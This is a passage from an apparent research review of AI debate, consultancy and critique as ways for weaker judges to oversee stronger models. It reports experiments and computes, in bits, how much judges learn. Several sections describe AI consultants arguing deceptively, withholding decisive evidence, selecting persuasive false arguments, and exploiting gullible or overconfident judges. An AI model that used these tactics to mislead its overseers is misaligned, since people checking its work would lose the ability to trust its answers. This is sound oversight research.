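In a reply to the post, a researcher who had used random assignment defended it as a way to measure what supervision adds. If a model is known to be right 90% of the time, the judge can defer to it, and any protocol can add only a little information. Starting from 50% makes differences between protocols easier to detect. The same researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the system also chooses its answer. Another commenter doubted that truth has the advantage Roger's argument needs when only one side speaks. A skilled advocate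 can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one of them may accept it.

Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" and allowed that the post may have overstated the case for the open form. In a later exchange about the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its mistakes. That seems right, so the two forms are useful for different questions. Assigned consultancy tests how much a judge can learn from an adviser who may be lying. Open consultancy is closer to what a developer would use instead of debate, so outperforming only assigned consultancy doesn't yet show that debate is worth the extra resources.

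Researchers have kept using random assignment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) justifies it as fair to debate, and Carro and colleagues also assigned their consultants a side. A stronger baseline can still use random assignment. In the "double consultancy" of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge reads separate arguments for both answers, but neither consultant responds to the other. Because the judge gets both sides in either setup, any advantage of debate over this baseline comes from refutation.

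Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a similar idea on programming problems. Adding a second consultant made no detectable difference to the larger judge and made the smaller judge significantly worse. But each consultant defended its own answer, so the judge did not necessarily hear opposing sides.

### Information that changes no decision

A judge can gain information and still make no better decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict, and so will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results in full.

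Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and it clears the other 40. After an incriminating result, the judge believes the defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

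The judge's uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits. It rises to 1 bit in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%, for an average of 0.60 bits, so the investigation supplies 0.28 bits per case. Without the investigation, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. After it, the judge rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, and so is still right in 70 cases. The 30 errors are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

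A stricter judge gets more information but no more benefit. Suppose a judge thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts only when at least 90% sure of guilt. Of 300 defendants, 90 are guilty. The prosecutor now does best with an investigation that incriminates those 90 and just 10 innocent people. The judge gains 0.72 of the 0.88 bits available, and far more verdicts are correct. But by the judge's own standard, 10 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 90 wrongful acquittals they replace. The prosecutor always supplies just enough evidence to make convicting as good as acquitting by that standard.

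An AI system that chooses which tests to run on its own code and must report the results is in much the same position as the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who commits to full reporting does at least as well as under any other communication rules. The prosecutor would therefore not win more convictions from a perfectly rational judge by being allowed to hide or falsify results, though he might with a real one.

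Experiments that start from an even prior avoid this problem if both kinds of error are equally bad. The judge starts out indifferent between the two verdicts, so any well-founded shift in credence improves the decision. Ordinary review rarely starts from an even prior. A reviewer whose confidence in a function falls from 95% to 80% has learned something, but will still accept the function if 80% is good enough. To address this, researchers can also report how much the protocol improves decisions given the overseer's actual prior and how bad each kind of error would be.

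The number of bits a judge receives limits how much the judge's accuracy can improve. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, 0.01 bits cannot raise a calibrated judge's accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points. A low figure is therefore stronger evidence against a protocol than a high figure is in its favor.

### One advocate or two

A defense lawyer seems the obvious remedy for a manipulative prosecutor. Milgrom and Roberts examined when competition between advocates brings out the truth in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), assuming that the judge can verify whatever the advocates disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the central condition as requiring that, in every possible state of the world, somebody wants that state known. A debate between two opposed answers meets this condition because the debater with the right answer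 always wants the truth to come out.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that one advocate may be enough if the judge is sophisticated and well informed. If a passage in the story would settle the question and the consultant does not quote it, such a judge infers that it probably favors the other side. But to infer this, the judge needs to know what evidence the consultant could have produced. Dishonest consultants in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) often quoted passages that seemed to support them and left out the ones that would have proved them wrong. The judge could not tell whether they were hiding contrary evidence or there was none. Competition helps a judge in this position most when the advocates' interests are sharply opposed. Otherwise, Milgrom and Roberts conclude, an unsophisticated judge may go wrong even with several advocates.

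When time is short, the rules matter more than the number of advocates. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a question that depends on five points, each favoring one side or the other. The side favored by more points should win, but the judge has time for only two arguments. The advocates know all five points and cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The bits in the table are calculated from their results, with all combinations treated as equally likely.

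| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 cases | Information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate, who wins with any two arguments | 10 | 0.22 |
| Two advocates in turn, simple rule | 7 | 0.28 |
| Two advocates at the same time, best rule | 5 | 0.37 |
| One advocate, best rule | 4 | 0.55 |
| Two advocates in turn, best rule | 3 | 0.56 |

The judge makes one mistake fewer with the best debate than with the best single-advocate rule, but gets almost the same information. The single-advocate rule divides the five points into a group of three and a group of two, and the advocate wins by proving two points from the same group. All four mistakes under this rule favor the advocate, so a verdict against the advocate is always right.

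The best debate rule is harder to follow. It specifies which replies defeat which arguments, even though all five points count equally. For example, only point 4 defeats point 3, and only point 2 defeats point 1. The rule works because a debater's choice of reply reveals something about the points left out. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a dispute about whether education has improved in most capital cities. One side has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the other has time to mention one city where it improved. Replying with Brussels would seem to concede that education did not improve in Manila. Half of 38 students thought that Manila would be a better reply than Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels.

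People are unlikely to apply a list of special cases, so Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that is easy to put into words. A debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one that is also outside the Far East. Debate under this rule leads to seven mistakes, as the table shows, and does worse than one advocate under a good rule. Their assumption that nobody can lie fits hidden-text tasks with verified quotations better than it fits disputes about reasoning.

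If debaters may do more than state points in their own favor, two moves are enough for the judge to avoid every mistake. The first debater lists three points as favorable, and the second wins by proving that any one of them is not. If most points favor the first debater, they can list three that really are favorable and win. Otherwise, at least one point on the list must be unfavorable, and the second debater knows which. The judge checks at most one point and gains a full bit of information.

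## How much do judges learn about a text they cannot read?

Two studies, published in 2023 and 2024, provide the most detailed measurements of what people learn about a hidden text. Their AI debaters were versions of GPT-4 and other models of that period, so the findings about AI debaters are now outdated, though the findings about human judges are less so.

Michael and colleagues ran the earlier study at New York University with 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. The hidden stories averaged 27,700 characters. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Two debaters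 could therefore quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. A consultant could write and quote twice as much as a debater, so the maximum amount of text per round was the same in both protocols.

The questions were hard. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, everyone with unlimited time got them right, and the answers depended on more than a sentence or two of the text. Some answers were still arguable, and from the debaters' ratings of the answer key, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time.

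Judges received the logarithmic score, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who is 90% confident still gains by continuing if another round will raise that confidence by about two percentage points. The judges earned an hourly wage, so their scores counted only towards a leaderboard.

The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The judges were human throughout. Together the four conditions came to 413 sessions, with these reported results:

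| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Bits per round | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The researchers sorted the judges' answers into ten-point bands by final confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between the judges' confidence in each band and the share of answers in that band that were right.

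A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. The average judge beat that score in human debate but, as Michael and colleagues point out, fell short of it in the other three conditions. Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty, which takes off 0.2 points over four rounds. Without the penalty, the three averages would be between −1.04 and −0.95, about the same as reporting 50%. Yet these judges picked the right answer 74% to 80% of the time, so their verdicts carried information that their credences, taken at face value, did not.

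### Why 84% accuracy was worth a quarter of a bit

The following figures are in bits per session and are calculated from the reported results. The verdict figures assume that both answers are equally common and that judges are equally accurate whichever is correct. One estimate of the evidence gained multiplies the bits per round by the average number of rounds. The other takes the average score, adds back 0.05 for each round, and adds 1, because a judge with an even prior starts from a score of −1.

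| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the verdicts | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Evidence gained, from bits per round | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Evidence gained, from average score | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the average gain per round by the average number of rounds can give a badly wrong estimate. If one debate gives the judge 0.9 bits in a single round and another gives nothing in five, the average gain is 0.45 bits per debate. Averaging the two per-round rates, 0.9 and 0, and multiplying by the average of three rounds gives 1.35 bits, which is more than a judge with an even prior can gain. The estimate from the score avoids this problem because it averages whole sessions. It has a smaller problem, which is that every figure in the last row should be 0.05 lower if judges were not penalized for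 the first round. The two estimates agree closely for human debate. For human consultancy they fall on either side of zero, and the safest reading is that judges gained nothing measurable.

Judges' credences therefore yielded at least 0.12 fewer bits per session than their verdicts in human debate, and about 0.17 fewer in human consultancy. Overconfidence is enough to explain both losses. A judge who is right 84% of the time and always reports 95% has a calibration error of 0.11, the same as in the human debates, and gains 0.25 bits of evidence. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 91% has a calibration error of 0.17, the same as in the human consultancies, and gains −0.004 bits. Real judges varied their confidence, and in the debates they were underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it, so the close match is partly luck. But the overconfident reports matter most.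 When judges in the human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Reporting 99% at that accuracy gains 0.19 bits, while reporting 88% would gain 0.47.

These averages are also imprecise. If every judge had behaved like the two imaginary judges, the 95% confidence interval for human debate would run from about 0 to 0.5 bits, and the difference between debate and consultancy would be 0.25 bits, give or take 0.38. The difference in accuracy is only slightly more certain. Michael and colleagues put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 4%, and at just under 5% after allowing for differences between judges. They also started the consultancies in June and the AI sessions in July, months after the first human debates, so the mix of participants changed between conditions.

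Even so, human debates revealed less of the story than human consultancies did, an average of 3.5% against 5.8%, and left the judge more accurate. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the judge's distrust. The judge gives little weight to a consultant's claims without a quotation, because nobody is there to challenge them. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility without a quotation if the opponent fails to refute it.

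### A larger test with AI debaters

GPT-4 had done no better in debate than in consultancy at New York University. The 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, found a different result. The researchers used the same collection of stories, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the arguments. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. The researchers trained 30 recruits as judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. An unaided judge, human or model, saw only the question and two answers. The table shows the reported accuracies, along with bits calculated under the same assumptions as before.

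| | Human judges | Information in the verdict (bits) | Model judges | Information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 0.47 | 76% | 0.20 |
| Consultancy | 78% | 0.24 | 54% | 0.005 |
| Unaided | 60% | 0.03 | 48% | 0.001 |

Human judges got almost twice as much information from debate as from consultancy, and model judges got almost none from consultancy. Debate looks less impressive in bits than in accuracy. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, and Khan and colleagues calculate that debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between an unaided judge and that one. Accuracy of 92.5% corresponds to 0.62 bits, and debate gave model judges only about a third of that.

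The human judges' credences were also better calibrated than those of the earlier judges in New York. They tended to be underconfident, which loses less information than being overconfident by the same amount. Someone who is right 88% of the time gains 0.47 bits by reporting 88%, 0.44 by reporting 80% and 0.39 by reporting 96%. The form also limited credences to between 5% and 95%, so a judge with an even prior could lose at most 3.3 bits on a single error. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%, which implies about 77% on the rest. Someone who hears the verdict and knows whether the judge's confidence was at least 75% gets about 0.51 bits, slightly more than the 0.47 from the verdict alone.

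Model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, yet it was more than 98% confident both times. The table's estimate of 0.20 bits therefore applies only to the judges' verdicts, and anyone who took their stated confidence literally would have gained less information.

AI debate worked here but not in New York. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models good enough at debating for results to appear. That may be part of the explanation, but the team's first trial with human judges also used GPT-4 with a 32,000-token context window, as Michael and colleagues had, and did not try to select the most persuasive arguments. Accuracy in debates without judge questions was at least 86% in all the team's GPT-4 trials, compared with 78% in New York. The prompts, the fixed three rounds and the selection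 of judges may have mattered as much as the debaters' ability.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues studied what happens as AI systems get better at winning debates. They made their models more persuasive without retraining them. In the main method, best-of-N, a model writes up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model that hasn't read the story picks the one most likely to convince a judge. No step in the selection rewards truth. The team then ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess.

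Stronger debaters nevertheless made the judge more accurate. Both sides could use the added persuasiveness, but it helped debaters with the right answer more, because the story contains better evidence for what happened in it than for what did not, and stronger debaters are better at finding that evidence. Within each family of models, the stronger debaters used more verified quotations. In a separate trial, human judges were also less accurate after debates between two weaker models than after debates between GPT-4 models.

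Consultancy went the other way, and the arithmetic shows why. A consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ × (share convinced by a right consultant) + ½ × (1 − share convinced by a wrong consultant)

For example, a consultant who convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 30% when wrong leaves the judge 75% accurate. If training raises those rates to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to 60%, and the information in a verdict falls from 0.19 bits to 0.03. A consultant who always wins reduces it to zero. In a debate one side has to lose, so persuasiveness alone can't cause this loss of information. Khan and colleagues also suggest that their models had more room to improve when wrong, because training for helpfulness and honesty had already made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Best-of-N gave them a chance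 to find deceptive arguments that they would rarely have written otherwise.

The model judges' 54% accuracy in consultancy also partly reflects their gullibility. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a later study by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, found that the model judge agreed with Khan's strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with the consultant that often cannot be more than 60% accurate, whatever the consultant says. One of the researchers behind the New York debates called this judge "way too exploitable" in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

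### Questions that made no difference

Half of the human debates in Khan's study let the judge comment and ask questions after each round. These judges were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. Model judges did slightly worse when they could intervene. These results surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

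A likely reason is that the debaters were already trying to show the judge the most decisive passages, and a judge who has not read the story has little idea what else to ask for. Unanswered questions played a part in only 5% of the mistaken debate verdicts. More rounds did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two, and Kenton and colleagues later found no significant difference between one round and three. Pilot debates had led the New York team to the opposite view. In those pilots, debaters who heard nothing from the judge repeated themselves, left basic confusions unresolved and often stopped too early. Khan's debates had a fixed length, so debaters could not stop too early.

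The result applies only to debate. Khan's study did not test consultancy without questions, because both versions included them. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions when the human judge did not. In consultancies with model judges, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, and the researchers think repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree.

### What verified quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues had debaters place quotations between special tags. A program marked a quotation as verified if its words occurred in the story in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The check guarantees that a passage exists, but not that it is representative or that it means what the debater claims.

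To test how much quotations mattered, Kenton and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo judges three versions of debate and consultancy: quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could make things up. They did best with quotations alone, which means that adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find bare quotations hard to follow and because real systems give explanations. They conclude that the judges' accuracy came more from the quotation check than from the arguing, and they doubt that people overseeing far more capable systems will have such a tool.

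No one ran the same test with human judges, but 81% of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire said that they relied mostly on the quotations. The amount of quotation cannot be the deciding factor, because the human consultants in New York quoted more than the debaters but did not inform their judges better. The choice of passages matters more, and in a debate, someone who wants the truth to come out chooses half of them.

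Checking quotes against the story makes the measured bits harder to apply to other settings. A judge who reads a verified quote knows for certain that it appears in the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful debates to need an equivalent, such as trusted sources or experimental data. They add that a model may know things that no document states, which it could not quote.

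### Where the evidence was lost

Both teams read the transcripts behind mistaken verdicts and recorded what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistaken verdicts. Michael and colleagues examined about 25 from human debates and about 25 from human consultancies, so one case changes their percentages by about four points. A mistake could have several causes, and the two teams did not define the causes in exactly the same way.

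| Cause of mistaken verdicts | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge missed something important | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | n/a |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | n/a | 52% | 74% |

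In debates, most of the lost evidence never reached the judge. The story often contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the honest debater didn't quote it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. In New York, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. In 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts in Khan's study, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with short passages.

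Better debaters might recover much of this. In the New York debates, judges made some of their mistakes when the honest debater used the evidence badly. If perfect use of the evidence had reversed all of those mistakes and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%, and the information in a verdict from 0.37 bits to 0.58. These figures are upper limits, because many of those mistakes also had other causes. Michael and colleagues also warn that dishonest debaters would improve too.

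Judges in New York also overlooked clear arguments or let a debater play on a mistaken intuition, in 29% of the mistaken debate verdicts. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could expose a lie in them. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing which side they favored. The researchers suspect that the tedium of another round put judges off, which the penalty of 0.05 had not accounted for. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations, which would take little effort to try.

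In consultancies, the most common cause of judges' errors was that a dishonest consultant withheld evidence. Judges could sometimes extract it through careful questioning. Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when the hidden material is larger or the consultant is more skilled, whereas they expect honest debaters to make fewer errors as they become more skilled. When human experts replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Both changes matched this expectation, but neither was statistically significant.

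### Later tests

Arnesen and his co-authors narrowed these conclusions the most. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about the same kind of story. They also retrained the GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts from the two earlier studies until it was better calibrated and less inclined to agree with a consultant. As before, the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, gaining four percentage points over the course of training. But training consultants to be more convincing produced no clear trend in the judge's accuracy, so the decline that Khan's team had seen may have been due in large part to their judge.

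Their double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants side by side, did almost as well as debate. The bits in this table are again calculated from the reported accuracies.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy | Information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 0.10 |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% | 0.14 |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% | 0.19 |
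| Debate | 77% | 0.22 |

Double consultancy provided about three quarters of debate's advantage over a single consultant. Refutation can account for at most the remaining 0.03 bits, and perhaps for none of it, because one-round debates, which leave no room for refutation, did just as well as two-round ones. The difference might instead come from training, in which debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story and consultants learned to repeat themselves. Refutation may still help judges when the debaters are more skilled than an 8-billion-parameter model. In the New York experiment, judges rated how well debaters answered their opponents at 2.5 out of 5 for people and 1.6 for GPT-4.

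Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more hidden-text tasks, one based on Wikipedia articles and the other on experts' explanations of difficult science questions. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that the weakest of the four judge models did no better with debate than alone. More persuasive debaters still made the judge more accurate, but by less than in Khan's study, and picking the best of four arguments did not noticeably help.

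Researchers still test judges on stories they cannot read. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, debaters read the text and the judge sees only the transcript. But the results in bits may not hold for other kinds of gap between judge and system. Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, thought hiding information was a good set-up for the models of the time, but he wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-5 models with nothing hidden, and said a failure there would count against debate. When Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters saw, the advantage over an unaided judge mostly shrank or disappeared. Newer studies, such as that of Elasky and colleagues, have concentrated on this harder case.

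## How much do critiques and debates add when the judge can see the whole task?

A judge who can read everything the debaters read doesn't need them to quote it. A debate or critique can then help only by pointing out something the judge lacked the time or skill to notice, such as an input that breaks a program or a false step in a proof. Early evidence that this helps was weak.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in which people debated questions about the QuALITY stories before human judges. The debates lasted one round in one experiment and two in the other. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues take these results, and some from Khan's team, as a sign that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text.

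### Mathematics, logic, code and pictures

Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2024. In six of their nine datasets, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. These six covered school mathematics problems with short programs as the candidate answers, logic puzzles, general exam questions, very hard science questions, questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and college-level questions with pictures. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models served as judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

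| Judge | Task | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Text | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Text | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Text | Worse |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Pictures | No significant difference (p = .11) |

The researchers think the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges are the most informative about oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Debate helped one of the two relevant judges, and even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for two comparisons. Debate did beat assigned consultancy, but on the picture questions the judge was significantly less accurate with a consultant than with no help.

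One reason may be that developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, not on judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges for the role. They also read 24 debates on text-only tasks in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In half of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer. Telling judges to reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference to their accuracy or reduced it.

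In the tests described so far, the experimenters assigned the sides. Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and an opponent must defend the other. Judges agreed with the first debater less often than with an open consultant. They rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. On the visible tasks, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall as in open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate.

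Agreeing with the model tends to make a judge more accurate, because the model's right choices outnumbered its wrong ones by about five to one on the text-only visible questions. A judge who becomes one percentage point less accurate on the right choices has to become about five points more accurate on the wrong ones to keep the same overall accuracy. Open debate may still be the better protocol for training, because a judge who agrees with a model's mistakes rewards them.

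### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a weaker model, the judge, can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The two then exchange arguments, and the judge, which sees the problem and the solution throughout, accepts or rejects the solution. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

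The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers' score, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, is called macro-F1. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. F1 combines them:

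F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. When 74% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts every answer scores only 0.42.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
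| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three pairings. In the other two, the experiment was large enough to show that a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely. The estimated gains on the puzzles are much less precise, with 95% confidence intervals of 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and 6 to 26 for the Opus pair.

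The next table gives the mutual information between the judge's verdict and the truth, in bits per answer, calculated from the reported error rates. The calculation assumes that each model's share of correct solutions was the same in every condition. A perfect judge would supply between 0.83 and 0.97 bits, depending on the pairing. The last column shows the result when the critic's own "agree" or "disagree" is used as the verdict.

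| Stronger model | Judge sees solution only | Solution and its defense (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate | Critic's vote by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

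In the three pairings where debate worked, it supplied at least twice as much information as consultancy. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. F1 rose by 21 to 25 points on wrong solutions and by 4 to 7 points on correct ones.

A defense without a critic also gave the puzzle judges some information, but it made them more likely to accept both correct and wrong solutions. When the Opus judge saw only the solution, it rejected a correct solution on 21% of puzzles and accepted a wrong one on 16%. When it also saw the defense, those rates changed to 2.5% and 28%. A developer who trained on the verdicts given after a defense would therefore reward more wrong solutions.

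### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between their pairings by two conditions that must both hold. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's claims as something to check.

The first condition is easy to see in bits. In the three successful pairings, the critic's vote carried at least three times as much information as the verdict of a judge who saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic's vote carried less than its judge's unaided verdict, and for the smaller Qwen pair the two were nearly equal. All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose critiques did not help, so the more obvious explanation, that checking is easier than solving, does not explain why only some pairings succeeded.

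For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, which gave it a second opinion to read. No person has confirmed these labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

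Two transcripts show the difference. One problem was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The larger Qwen judge first accepted a faulty program after running it on the sample inputs and one trivial case. When a critic pointed out that the program allowed totals too small for any tree, the judge made up a three-node example, traced the program on it and found the error. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which a special rule handled zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

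The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings. Both conditions held in three, and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show which condition matters more. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, and some other advantage of those models might be responsible.

In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's verdict after reading a critique carried slightly less information than the critic's vote alone, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used the vote without the judge. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic may be dishonest, but this experiment did not test dishonest critics.

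### How the baseline changes the gain

The large gain for the bigger Qwen pair depended partly on a poor baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own check before deciding. Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler prompt without these instructions and also replaced the judge with the 122B model itself.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain in points |
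|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores barely changed, so the gain shrank almost entirely because the judge did better without a critic. The researchers regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, and the gains there may be similarly inflated. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, though, partly because that judge began to return verdicts in the wrong format.

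Even with the strongest judge and the simpler prompt, a single critique raised macro-F1 by 5.7 points over showing the judge the solution alone. The critic and judge were the same model in this case, so a separate review of the solution helped even when the critic was no more capable than the judge.

After the first critique, the rest of the debate added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The critique alone cost 27% to 49% as much per problem as the full debate, excluding the cost of writing the solution. A team that wants more accurate verdicts on tasks like these can therefore stop after one critique. Later rounds might still be useful when developers train models on debates, which this experiment did not do.

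### Giving critiques to people

Work with human reviewers began with critiques rather than debates. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize. As models get larger, the critic's advantage over the reviewer can therefore grow while the faults become harder to find.

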